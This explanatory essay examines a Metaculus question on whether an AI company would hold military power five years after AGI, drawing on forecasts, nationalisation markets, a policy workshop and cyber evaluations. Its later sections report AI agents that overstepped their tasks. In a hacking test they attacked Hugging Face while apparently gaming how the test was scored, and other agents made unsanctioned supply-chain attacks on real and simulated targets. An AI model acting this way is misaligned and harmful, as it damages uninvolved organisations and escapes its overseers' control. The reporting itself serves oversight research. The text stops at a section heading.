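# Would AI companies hold significant military power within five years of AGI? The question and its forecasts

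## What the question asks

Private companies, more than governments, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and people who study AI governance have long asked how much power those companies might gain. will_aldred (2024) posted the question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* on Metaculus, an online platform that combines people's probabilities for future events into one forecast. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do for pay. The question opened on 23 July 2024 and is scheduled to close and resolve on 1 January 2036. By November 2025, 59 people had answered it, with a combined forecast of 6 per cent.

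The question belongs to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions about what the world might look like five years after AGI arrives. Others in the series cover employment, extreme poverty, economic growth and nuclear deterrence. In *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, will_aldred, who worked at Metaculus at the time, gave his reason for asking the question, which was that the leaders of AGI companies talk readily about the scientific advances they expect but seem deliberately vague about how much power their firms would have afterwards. A separate question, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024), covers economic power, so wealth alone presumably does not make a company a military power.

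Unless a question's text states otherwise, the whole series assumes that AGI has not caused human extinction. A forecast on the military question is therefore the probability that an AI company is a military power, given that AGI has arrived and humanity has survived it. This excludes some futures in which a company armed itself and the result was extinction. To get the probability that humanity survives and an AI company is a military power, one multiplies the forecast by the probability of survival, about which people disagree widely. The forecast on the series' own extinction question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), was 2 per cent in October 2025. At that figure, a conditional forecast of 10 per cent gives a combined probability of 9.8 per cent. will_aldred put his own "p(doom)", or probability of an AI catastrophe, at around 60 per cent. If all of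 that were extinction within the five years, the combined probability would be 4 per cent.

A forecasting question resolves as Yes or No according to its written resolution criteria, so these matter more than its title. The archived copies of this question do not include them. A copy from early 2025 has no criteria, and one from November 2025 has the heading "Resolution Criteria" with nothing under it. The archived copy of a sister question, *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024), has the same gap, which points more to an archiving fault than to a question written without rules. Either way, the rules can't be reliably inferred from the title.

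In the title, "an AI company" means any AI company in any country. "Be" refers to the company's status at the five-year mark, so, read literally, the title excludes a firm that armed itself in the second year and lost everything to a government takeover in the fourth. The title doesn't specify how much force makes a company a "power".

### The terms

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, defines AGI as AI systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Because the definition covers only cognitive work, a system could meet it by writing software, planning supply routes and designing aircraft, even if it couldn't load a truck. The report also describes AGI as a contested term, which people use inconsistently and some reject. Others prefer "transformative AI",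 a label for the technology's effects on society. A forecasting question may also set a narrower test for AGI, which matters a good deal for when the five years start.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An AI company is a private firm that develops frontier models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a larger group that owns such a firm. Including the parent group matters because it may own satellites, factories or vehicles that its AI subsidiary does not, and the same executives may control all of them. The definition excludes government laboratories, as well as companies that a state has fully taken over, since any weapons those companies have are then the state's.

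States claim a monopoly on force, meaning the exclusive right to use organised violence on their territory or to license others to use it. A security firm with armed guards does not breach the monopoly if the state permits it, and neither does a contractor that flies drones on an army's orders. An AI company could therefore command many weapons and still serve its government. It could also be a rival to the government without owning any weapons.

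### Four things military power could mean

"A military power" usually means a state with substantial armed forces, such as France but not Luxembourg. Applied to a company, the phrase could mean several quite different things.

The most literal form of military power is *own force*, meaning weapons, drones, robots or personnel that the company itself commands. A developer that bought ten thousand armed drones to defend its data centres, with its own executives giving the order to fire, would have significant power of this kind. A dozen guards would not be enough, and reasonable people would differ on where between the two to set the threshold.

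A company might also have *own capability*, meaning that it could do military-grade harm without fielding anything. For example, it might keep in-house a model that could shut down another country's electricity grid. The company may never use the model, and outsiders may not know what it can do. Whoever resolved the question would have to judge an unused ability, probably from the company's own test results.

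*Supplier leverage* is the influence a company has over a state's military because the military would lose something it needs if the company withdrew. Ukraine's armed forces, for example, rely on Starlink, a satellite network owned by the American company SpaceX. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could have similar leverage because it can switch the service off. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving this sense out. In a February 2026 paper on international security, OpenAI observed that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation that later transformed naval warfare. The countries whose ships carried the clocks became naval powers, rather than the clockmakers. AGI could likewise transform war and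 leave its developers as mere vendors. The analogy is weaker when the developer runs the model itself, because a chronometer keeps working without its maker's cooperation.

The last sense is *captured force*, meaning a state's own forces under the control of a company or its leaders. For example, a chief executive could command thousands of an army's drones if his engineers had secretly programmed the software that steers them to obey him. Capture can also happen without a plot. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, describes tabletop exercises in which players act out a race to build superintelligence. In some of them, inattentive governments cede power to the leading company. What players do in a game is thin evidence about what real governments would do, but it does show that a state might hand over control without a fight.

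The answer can depend on which of these senses is used. For example, a company in 2035 might supply the models behind an army's logistics and targeting and keep a powerful cyber-attack model in-house, but own no weapons and obey its government. It would have no force of its own and would have captured none, so the answer in those two senses is No. The answer is Yes if the question is about the company's own capability, and probably Yes if it is about supplier leverage, provided the army could not replace the company quickly.

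In ordinary usage, having military power tends to mean that the company or its leaders decide when to use force. Few people would call a maker of jet engines a military power, even if an air force could not fly without it. Own force and captured force are therefore the safest readings of the title, own capability is arguable and supplier leverage is the most generous. But forecasters may have read it differently, and a combined forecast can hide such differences in interpretation. If half of them had own force in mind and gave 1 per cent, while the other half had supplier leverage in mind and gave 30 per cent, the average would be 15.5 per cent, a figure none of them believes. When he announced the series, will_aldred similarly wrote that, on certain long-term questions, one should examine how forecasters are reasoning before giving their numbers much weight.

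### When the five years begin

The question's deadline depends on when AGI arrives, but neither the archived question nor the introduction to the series defines AGI. Two older Metaculus questions could supply a definition, though their tests are very different. The easier test, from Anthony (2020), is for the first "weakly general" AI system. The harder one, from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), is the more natural candidate, but nothing in the surviving text ties the military question to it.

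Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on a prediction market, reproduces its criteria in full. A single, unified software system must be able to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can exchange text, images and audio with it and do their best to expose it as a machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people;
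- score at least 75 per cent on every task, and 90 per cent on average, in a question-and-answer test of expert knowledge by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.

These rules have changed. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of Metaculus's page from March 2026, in which the third test requires only the 90 per cent average.

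The model car requirement in Metaculus's definition of AGI matters to military power because it affects how capable robots would be during the five years. Negele and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that progress on physical tasks had lagged behind progress on cognitive ones, and that impressive robot demonstrations often depended on a person operating the robot remotely. If that lag persists, AI will meet their cognitive definition of AGI some time before it meets Metaculus's. The five years would then start earlier under the cognitive definition and end with less mature robots. Under the Metaculus definition, they would start with AI that can already do fine manual work, which would be a considerable advantage for a company that wants to build or run its own machines.

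Under the Metaculus criteria, the official date of AGI is the day someone first publicly describes the system and its abilities, and a credible statement from the developers is enough to satisfy the test. A company could therefore use such a system privately for months before the five-year period began, and could start that period with its own announcement.

AGI must arrive by 1 January 2031 for a full five years to pass before 1 January 2036. Since the military question opened, the median forecast for the first general AI system has repeatedly moved back and forth across the 2031 date.

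| Forecast as of | Median date for the first general AI system | Five years later | Relative to 1 January 2036 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | 1 January 2037 | one year after | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 4 April 2035 | nine months before | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | June 2038 | about two and a half years after | Anthony |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | September 2037 | 20 months after | Longterm Wiki |
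| July 2026 | October 2032 | October 2037 | 21 months after | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 8 November 2035 | about eight weeks before | Metaculus |

On the latest figure, the five years would end just before the scheduled resolution. In October 2026 the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036, which puts the five-year mark between March 2033 and October 2041. The forecast therefore implies only a slightly better than even chance that the five years will be over by the scheduled resolution. Negele and colleagues give 2030 to 2040, or potentially earlier, as the plausible window for AGI, and most of that window is too late for the five years to end on schedule. Using the weakly general system instead would avoid the problem, because its median forecast was September 2027 and its five years would end in September 2032.

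If AGI comes after the start of 2031, Metaculus could move the resolution date, annul the question, or resolve it on the facts as they stand on 1 January 2036, however few years have passed since AGI. We can't tell which of these the rules provide for without the missing criteria. The closing date doesn't help, because the sister questions on extinction, economic dominance and philosophical competence all share it, and it looks like a setting for the whole series.

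The effect on a forecast could be large. Suppose someone expects AGI in October 2032 and thinks that an AI company has a 2 per cent chance of being a military power after three years and an 8 per cent chance after five. She should enter 8 per cent if she expects Metaculus to wait until October 2037, but something close to 2 per cent if she expects the question to resolve on schedule, 39 months after AGI. The months between those two dates might well be the important ones, because superintelligent AI could arrive during them. Metaculus's forecasters put the median gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI at 28 months, with a middle half that runs from about 8 months to 117.

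The sensible reading is the one in the title, five full years from whenever AGI arrives, regardless of Metaculus's calendar. But a low forecast on Metaculus may partly be a prediction about that calendar, and we can't tell from the number alone how large that part is.

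## What forecasters have said

In early 2025 the combined forecast on will_aldred's question was 10 per cent, from 55 people, with a range of 5 to 26 per cent. By November 2025 four more people had answered and the forecast had fallen to 6 per cent, the latest value on record. People had left 20 comments by then, but the archived copies don't include their text, so the forecasters' reasons for choosing such a low figure and then lowering it are missing.

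The fall is weak evidence that opinion changed. Four newcomers with very low answers would move a simple median (the middle answer when all are ranked) down only two places. Some of the original 55 probably lowered their answers too, but a few people could still account for the whole change.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus reports a weighted median of each person's most recent forecast, giving newer forecasts more weight. Half of the total weight lies on either side of that figure, and the range beside it covers the middle half. In early 2025, about a quarter of the weight was therefore on forecasts of 26 per cent or more, so the outcome had more support than the low median suggests.

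A median doesn't depend on how high the high forecasts are. If everyone at 26 per cent or above had entered 90 per cent instead, the combined forecast would still have been 10 per cent, but the mean would have risen steeply. On the sister question about one AI company dominating the world economy, Metaculus showed a median of 7.0 per cent and a mean of 14.1 per cent in October 2024, when 32 people had answered. Ignoring any weighting, that gap could arise if 28 people averaged 7 per cent and the other four averaged 64 per cent, or if 24 people averaged 7 per cent and the other eight averaged 35 per cent. The two figures therefore don't show whether a few people think dominance is likely or a larger group thinks it is a serious possibility. The gap was smaller on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, where 36 forecasters had a median of 10.0 per cent and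 a mean of 13.5 per cent in autumn 2024.

Whether the mean or the median is the better summary depends on why the high forecasts are high. Some may come from people who misread the question or answered carelessly. Since nobody can enter less than zero, careless answers about an unlikely event tend to raise the mean, and the median protects well against this. But other high forecasts may reflect a different and defensible view of AGI, and the median gives them little weight. The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right. For an unlikely event with very serious consequences, the mean probably deserves at least as much attention as the median. If the ratios of mean to median on these two questions also held for the military one, its median of 6 per cent would correspond to a mean of roughly 8 to 12 per cent.

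### Related forecasts

Forecasters think AGI is much more likely to upset the military balance than to turn a company into a military power. In October 2025, the combined forecast from 34 people on *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) was 30 per cent, five times the figure for an AI company holding significant military power. Forecasters may expect states to own whatever new weapons undermine deterrence, or to keep control of the firms that make them. But the two groups of forecasters may not overlap much, and deterrence could also fail for reasons unrelated to who owns the AI.

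The forecast on economic dominance is a more revealing comparison, because Metaculus's November 2025 page for will_aldred's military question put it at 6 per cent, the same as military power. Leverage over an army that depends on a company's software is much easier to achieve than dominance of the world economy, so forecasters who understood military power in that sense should have given it a much higher probability. The equal figures suggest that most of them read "military power" strictly, as a company having its own force or something close to it.

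Other questions in the series suggest what kind of world these forecasters expect. In October 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4 per cent a year, from 35 people, with a middle half of 3.4 to 11.6 per cent. The forecast for the share of Americans in work was 39.7 per cent, from 28 people, compared with a little under 60 per cent today. Such a fall in employment would be an enormous upheaval, but at 7.4 per cent a year the world economy would still take about ten years to double. People who expect far faster change should probably also expect a wider gap between the leading AI company and everyone else, including governments. If so, they have reason to put the chance of AI companies holding significant military power above 6 per cent.

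### Bets on a government takeover

A government that takes over an AI company also takes over its weapons, so the chance of a takeover affects how likely AI companies are to hold significant military power. Several forecasts come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability.

Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers the period before 2029. Kalshi, an American real-money exchange, has a similar contract with a deadline one year later. PredictMarketCap (2026) and Octagon AI have both recorded its price. On Manifold, where traders use play money, *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* requires direct managerial authority that is dominant, if not complete, while *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* requires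 federal ownership or control of a major laboratory.

Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* distinguishes "hard" from "soft" nationalisation. Hard nationalisation means majority ownership by the federal government, or comprehensive control, for example by making all staff federal employees and classifying all research. Soft nationalisation is far easier to satisfy, as it requires only one measure in each of two of these three areas: management, operations and finance. Two government appointees on the board and a federal licence for large training runs would be enough. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* uses the same categories.

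| Event | Deadline | Probability | Date of figure | Participation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US control of any US AI company or project | before 2029 | 20% | autumn 2025 | 82 forecasters | Metaculus |
| US operational control of any private AI company or project | before 2030 | 37% | March 2026 | not given | PredictMarketCap |
| The same Kalshi contract | before 2030 | 40% | June 2026 | 419 contracts | Octagon AI |
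| US control of OpenAI or its major technologies | before 2030 | 37% | November 2024 | 67 traders | Manifold |
| The same | before 2030 | 30% | April 2025 | 84 traders | Manifold |
| The same | before 2030 | 21% | February 2026 | 88 traders | Manifold |
| US ownership or control of a major AI laboratory | before 2029 | 23% | September 2025 | 9 traders | Manifold |
| Soft nationalisation of any frontier AI company | by 2030 | 78% | September 2025 | 9 traders | Manifold |
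| Hard nationalisation of any frontier AI company | by 2030 | 47% | September 2025 | 9 traders | Manifold |
| Soft nationalisation of any frontier AI company | before 2030 | 75% | October 2025 | 2 forecasters | Metaculus |
| Hard nationalisation of any frontier AI company | before 2030 | 40% | October 2025 | 2 forecasters | Metaculus |

These figures aren't very consistent. The Kalshi price is about twice the Metaculus forecast, and one extra year is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the Kalshi prices are also several months more recent. In September 2025 Manifold's traders gave a 23 per cent chance to a federal takeover of a major laboratory before 2029 and a 47 per cent chance to the hard nationalisation of some frontier company by 2030. The second market has a slightly later deadline and may count more companies, but its test of control is, if anything, stricter. Each market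 had only nine traders, so the difference probably reflects who happened to trade.

Soft nationalisation, forecast at 78 per cent, could still leave a company with military power. A company with government directors and licensed training runs could own drones, or keep a cyber-attack model for its own use. The table's figures for hard nationalisation and for control of OpenAI come closest to measuring the chance that a government would stop a company from being an independent military actor.

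Markets on federal shareholdings are even weaker evidence about control, because a government can own shares without running the firm. In late 2026 CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* gave Intel as one example, with a federal stake of 10 per cent. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% on Bipartisan Push for US Ownership* reported that the price of a contract on the US government taking a stake in OpenAI before the end of the year rose from 50 to 64 per cent over three days in June 2026. In July Accrue listed a contract on a stake in OpenAI at 16 per cent and one on Anthropic at 20 per cent, each with about $1,000 of trading.

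### A workshop on who will build advanced AI

A more carefully documented forecast comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The report forecasts whether the US government or a private company would lead the project that first produces very powerful AI. The organisers listed 82 potential participants, invited 26 and recruited 11, six of them professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Department of Defense, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

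The workshop took place online over three hours and followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own, but IDEA doesn't require them to agree in the end. After some training in expressing confidence as a number, the participants privately entered their forecasts and reasons. The organisers then revealed everyone's answers under pseudonyms and showed the group data on past technologies. After a facilitated discussion, the participants made their final forecasts and the organisers averaged them.

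The forecasts concern a threshold the organisers called AIR-10, meaning an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms and architectures. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI made after 2022 and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which team was which. The threshold concerns AI research rather than war. The organisers chose it because automated research could lead within a few years to much stronger systems, possibly including ones that would be decisive in any conflict.

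They define a government-led project strictly. The government must decide whether and when to start or stop developing the system, and must also acquire the finished model to use as it sees fit. Daily government monitoring of a company's training run would not count, and neither would a law that made companies hand over models after building them.

Participants gave an average probability of 34 per cent that a government-led project builds AIR-10, assuming it first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28 per cent. The average 90 per cent interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent. The organisers asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information and to give the range in which that forecaster's answer would probably fall, so a wider interval means that participants thought they might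 be missing more.

They also divided the 34 per cent among five forms that a project could take.

| Form of project | Average probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private |
| Private contractor | 9% | One company volunteers and builds the system under contract |
| Government laboratory | 4% | One government laboratory does all the work |
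| Nationalisation | 4% | One company begins the project and a government laboratory takes it over |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | The government legally forces one company to build the system |

Four participants favoured a consortium because the government would not want to pick a winner among the companies. Four thought government laboratories were too far behind industry to reach AIR-10 first. On the overall question, the main argument for a government-led project was national security, especially if China seemed about to catch up. Four participants argued against it because the government would prefer to support private firms, and four because AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had acted. Three expected the government to acquire such a system after a company had built it, an outcome not included in the 34 per cent.

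Consortia, contractors and compelled companies account for 26 of the 34 percentage points, and private companies could do most of the building in all of those cases. This may explain much of the apparent disagreement with Metaculus, where forecasters in October 2026 gave an 87 per cent chance that the developers of the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation and an 11 per cent chance that they would be part of a government project. A company that builds AIR-10 under contract could count as government-led in the workshop and as a for-profit developer on Metaculus. The organisers also allowed for a contractor keeping its own copy of the model, so even a government-led project could leave a company with considerable military capability, depending on what the contract let it do.

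Participants gave a 46 per cent chance that the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency would primarily control a government-led project, if there is one. The experts said 53 per cent and the forecasters 40. Four participants argued that a security agency would be the natural home for such a system because the government would build it mainly for national security. One counterargument was that the Department of Energy has more high-performance computing. Multiplying the 34 per cent chance of a government-led project by 46 per cent gives about a 16 per cent chance that US military or intelligence officials control the project that builds the first AIR-10. In most of the remaining cases, the military and intelligence agencies would have to get the technology from someone else.

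The historical data pointed to a larger role for government. The organisers had collected 35 American innovations and sorted them into five overlapping reference classes. Government-led projects accounted for 40 per cent of general-purpose technologies (those with uses across the whole economy), 63 per cent of ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57 per cent of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 78 per cent of megaprojects and 23 per cent of past AI developments. With the classes weighted equally, the organisers' statistical tool gives 59 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 21 to 88. The participants ended up far below that. They had some reason to, since past AI developments, the class most like what they were forecasting, had the lowest figure. But someone who thinks of AGI mainly as a very expensive national project could start at 78 per cent, so the estimate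 depends on a prior judgement about what AGI is like.

The history and the discussion changed most forecasts only slightly. Eight of the eleven participants raised their overall forecast because of the historical data, mostly by small amounts. The initial forecasts accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the final ones (an R² of 0.9), so people who began with higher forecasts generally ended with higher ones, though this statistic can't detect a shift that everyone shares. Participants didn't become more certain either, as the average width of their intervals went from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. The organisers noted a similar lack of convergence in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier and larger exercise that also brought forecasters and experts together.

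### What the forecasts are worth

Very few people and very little money are behind any of these numbers. By June 2026, people had traded a total of 419 contracts in the Kalshi market. Each pays a dollar if it wins, so no more than a few hundred dollars was at stake. According to Octagon AI, the price fell by nine points on 16 April 2026 and rose by nine points two days later, with no event that would explain either move. By comparison, people had staked over $1.4 billion on the 2026 US midterm elections on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket combined, according to The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test*.

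Even busy prediction markets get things wrong. They gave Flávio Bolsonaro a chance of roughly 80 per cent in Brazil's 2026 presidential election and Francesca Hong 95 per cent in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and both lost. A few misses don't show that the markets are badly calibrated, because events given an 80 per cent chance should fail to happen one time in five. Elections happen often enough to show whether the markets are reliable, but nobody will be able to score the forecasts on AI companies and military power until the 2030s, and even then there will be just one result.

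The delay also weakens the incentive to be careful. Metaculus rewards accuracy with points and standing, but a forecaster who enters a number today won't receive most of them until at least 2036. Real money doesn't entirely solve this. Suppose a trader in June 2026 thought the true chance of a government takeover was 30 per cent rather than 40. She could buy "No" for 62 cents and expect to get back 70 cents, on average, at the start of 2030, a return of about 3.5 per cent a year before fees and any interest the exchange pays. That is hardly worth the trouble or the risk, so a mistaken price can persist for years. Kalshi also bars anyone with important non-public information from trading this contract, which is a sensible rule against insider dealing but keeps out many of the people who would know most.

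The question is also hard to answer, because a forecaster has to assume that AGI has arrived and humanity has survived it, imagine five more years, and then estimate a probability within that world. Even with a written handout and a session for clarifying the questions, several workshop participants at first overlooked that the question about military control assumed a government-led project, and the organisers had to treat the resulting answers as invalid. Forecasters on Metaculus generally work alone, and they may also have had different definitions of AGI and different timelines in mind.

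There is little evidence that anyone can forecast this far ahead. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, do better than subject experts over periods of about a year. For longer periods, the workshop's organisers found one 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues that gave some evidence of accuracy, but it used data collected for another purpose and covered only "slow-motion variables with low base-rates of change". Two studies, from 1994 and 2011, suggest that the Delphi method can work over decades, while the IDEA protocol is too new for anyone to have checked whether it does. The evidence doesn't cover the military question, which assumes the arrival of a technology that could quickly change states' control of armed force, something that has usually changed slowly.

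Because of this thin record, will_aldred, in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, considered comments especially valuable on long-term questions. He also took seriously an argument by the forecaster Nuño Sempere that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for such questions. The military forecast survives without its comments, which makes it weak by will_aldred's standard.

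The numbers are still worth using. Words such as "plausible" and "unlikely" mean very different probabilities to different people, so two researchers can agree that a corporate army is unlikely when one means 1 per cent and the other 25. Numbers make that disagreement visible. Groups also tend to forecast better than the individuals in them. The workshop's organisers add in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* that when experts and professional forecasters can't agree, a reader should not fall back on intuition, because the question is evidently hard and a quick guess is even more likely to be wrong. That seems right, but the average could be better than a guess and still be far from the truth.

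A forecast of 6 per cent from 59 people is some evidence against being confident either that an armed AI company is a fantasy or that AGI will lead to one. The forecast isn't precise enough to reliably distinguish 3 per cent from 12, and a few well-supported facts about what companies can do, or what governments would let them do, should be enough to move someone's estimate well away from 6 per cent. The early 2025 range of 5 to 26 per cent is a more useful starting point than either headline figure because it shows the forecasters' disagreement.

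## Cyber capability in company hands

Cyber attack requires fewer new assets than any other route to military power. A company that has trained a frontier model already has the computers to run many copies of it, and a model that is good at finding mistakes in software is usually good at exploiting them too. The company can therefore gain the ability to attack without anyone there setting out to make a weapon. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported significant advances in programming and cybersecurity in the same round of tests on Astra, a general-purpose model that the company released a month later as GPT-6 Astra.

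After testing a model, the company decides who may use which version. The public version has safeguards such as training to refuse harmful requests and filters that block them. Vetted security specialists may get a less restricted one. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* described one such version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to defenders through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic restricts access to its Claude Mythos model through a similar scheme, Project Glasswing, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. The developer can also run the model with no safeguards, as OpenAI does in some of its safety tests, so the most dangerous version stays inside the company.

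A company in this position has its own cyber capability and some influence over who is safe. If it lets one country's banks and ministries use its best model to search their systems for flaws and makes another country's wait, the second country stays exposed for longer. The US government can limit the company's choice, as it did when it restricted access to the latest versions of Mythos with an export-control directive that it has since lifted.

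### What the tests have measured

The most informative outside tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. It built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker must complete 32 steps to explore and fully control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

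A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a second network focused on operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery. A company can therefore hold a considerably stronger model than the one outsiders have just tested, even when both have the same name.

These targets were easy in important respects. AISI gave the models network access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access.

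AISI also measures how quickly models are improving, using a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

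Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used a similar method with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that the results depended heavily on how much computation a model could use. When the researchers raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens (chunks of text a model reads and writes) to ten million, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. This favours the large AI companies, which can afford to run a model for far longer than most outsiders.

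OpenAI sorts its models by risk under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

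On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named it the company's first Critical model, partly because Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the public release two days later. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

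OpenAI judged its own model against its own threshold, so outside evidence is important. Irregular, a security research firm, tested Astra on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports substantial improvement on easy, medium and hard challenges, but Astra solved none in the top "Elite" category.

Stronger support for OpenAI's rating came on 1 December 2026, when AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a much harder network. AISI had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has modern security controls and no planted route to the goal, and the models were given an objective but no hints. This setup is close to OpenAI's second condition. Mathur reported in *OpenAI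 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 | AISI |
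| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | December 2026 | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 | Mathur |

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's many caveats. Automated defences were running, but no human or AI team was there to respond, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. The UK's National Cyber Security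 Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, considers it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Several accidents in 2026 give some idea of whether a model would succeed against real organisations, which simulations can't show. In July, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), these were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which OpenAI had asked to solve a hacking challenge as part of a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research non-profit METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in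 the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored.

AISI also had an accident during a routine cyber evaluation, when agents took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In an October follow-up, AISI examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.

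These incidents are good evidence of capability, since the organisations were real and nobody had prepared them as targets. But they are poor evidence of military power, because no executive chose the victims or wanted anything from them, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. The incidents resemble a private army firing on a neighbouring town by mistake, which would show that its owner had weapons but controlled them poorly.

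It is unclear whether control is improving. OpenAI built a simulated version of the test behind the Hugging Face attack, in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of runs without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But AISI reported in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can evidently behave well in one test and badly in another, so a company can't easily tell from its own tests what a thousand agents would do.

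### What military power would require

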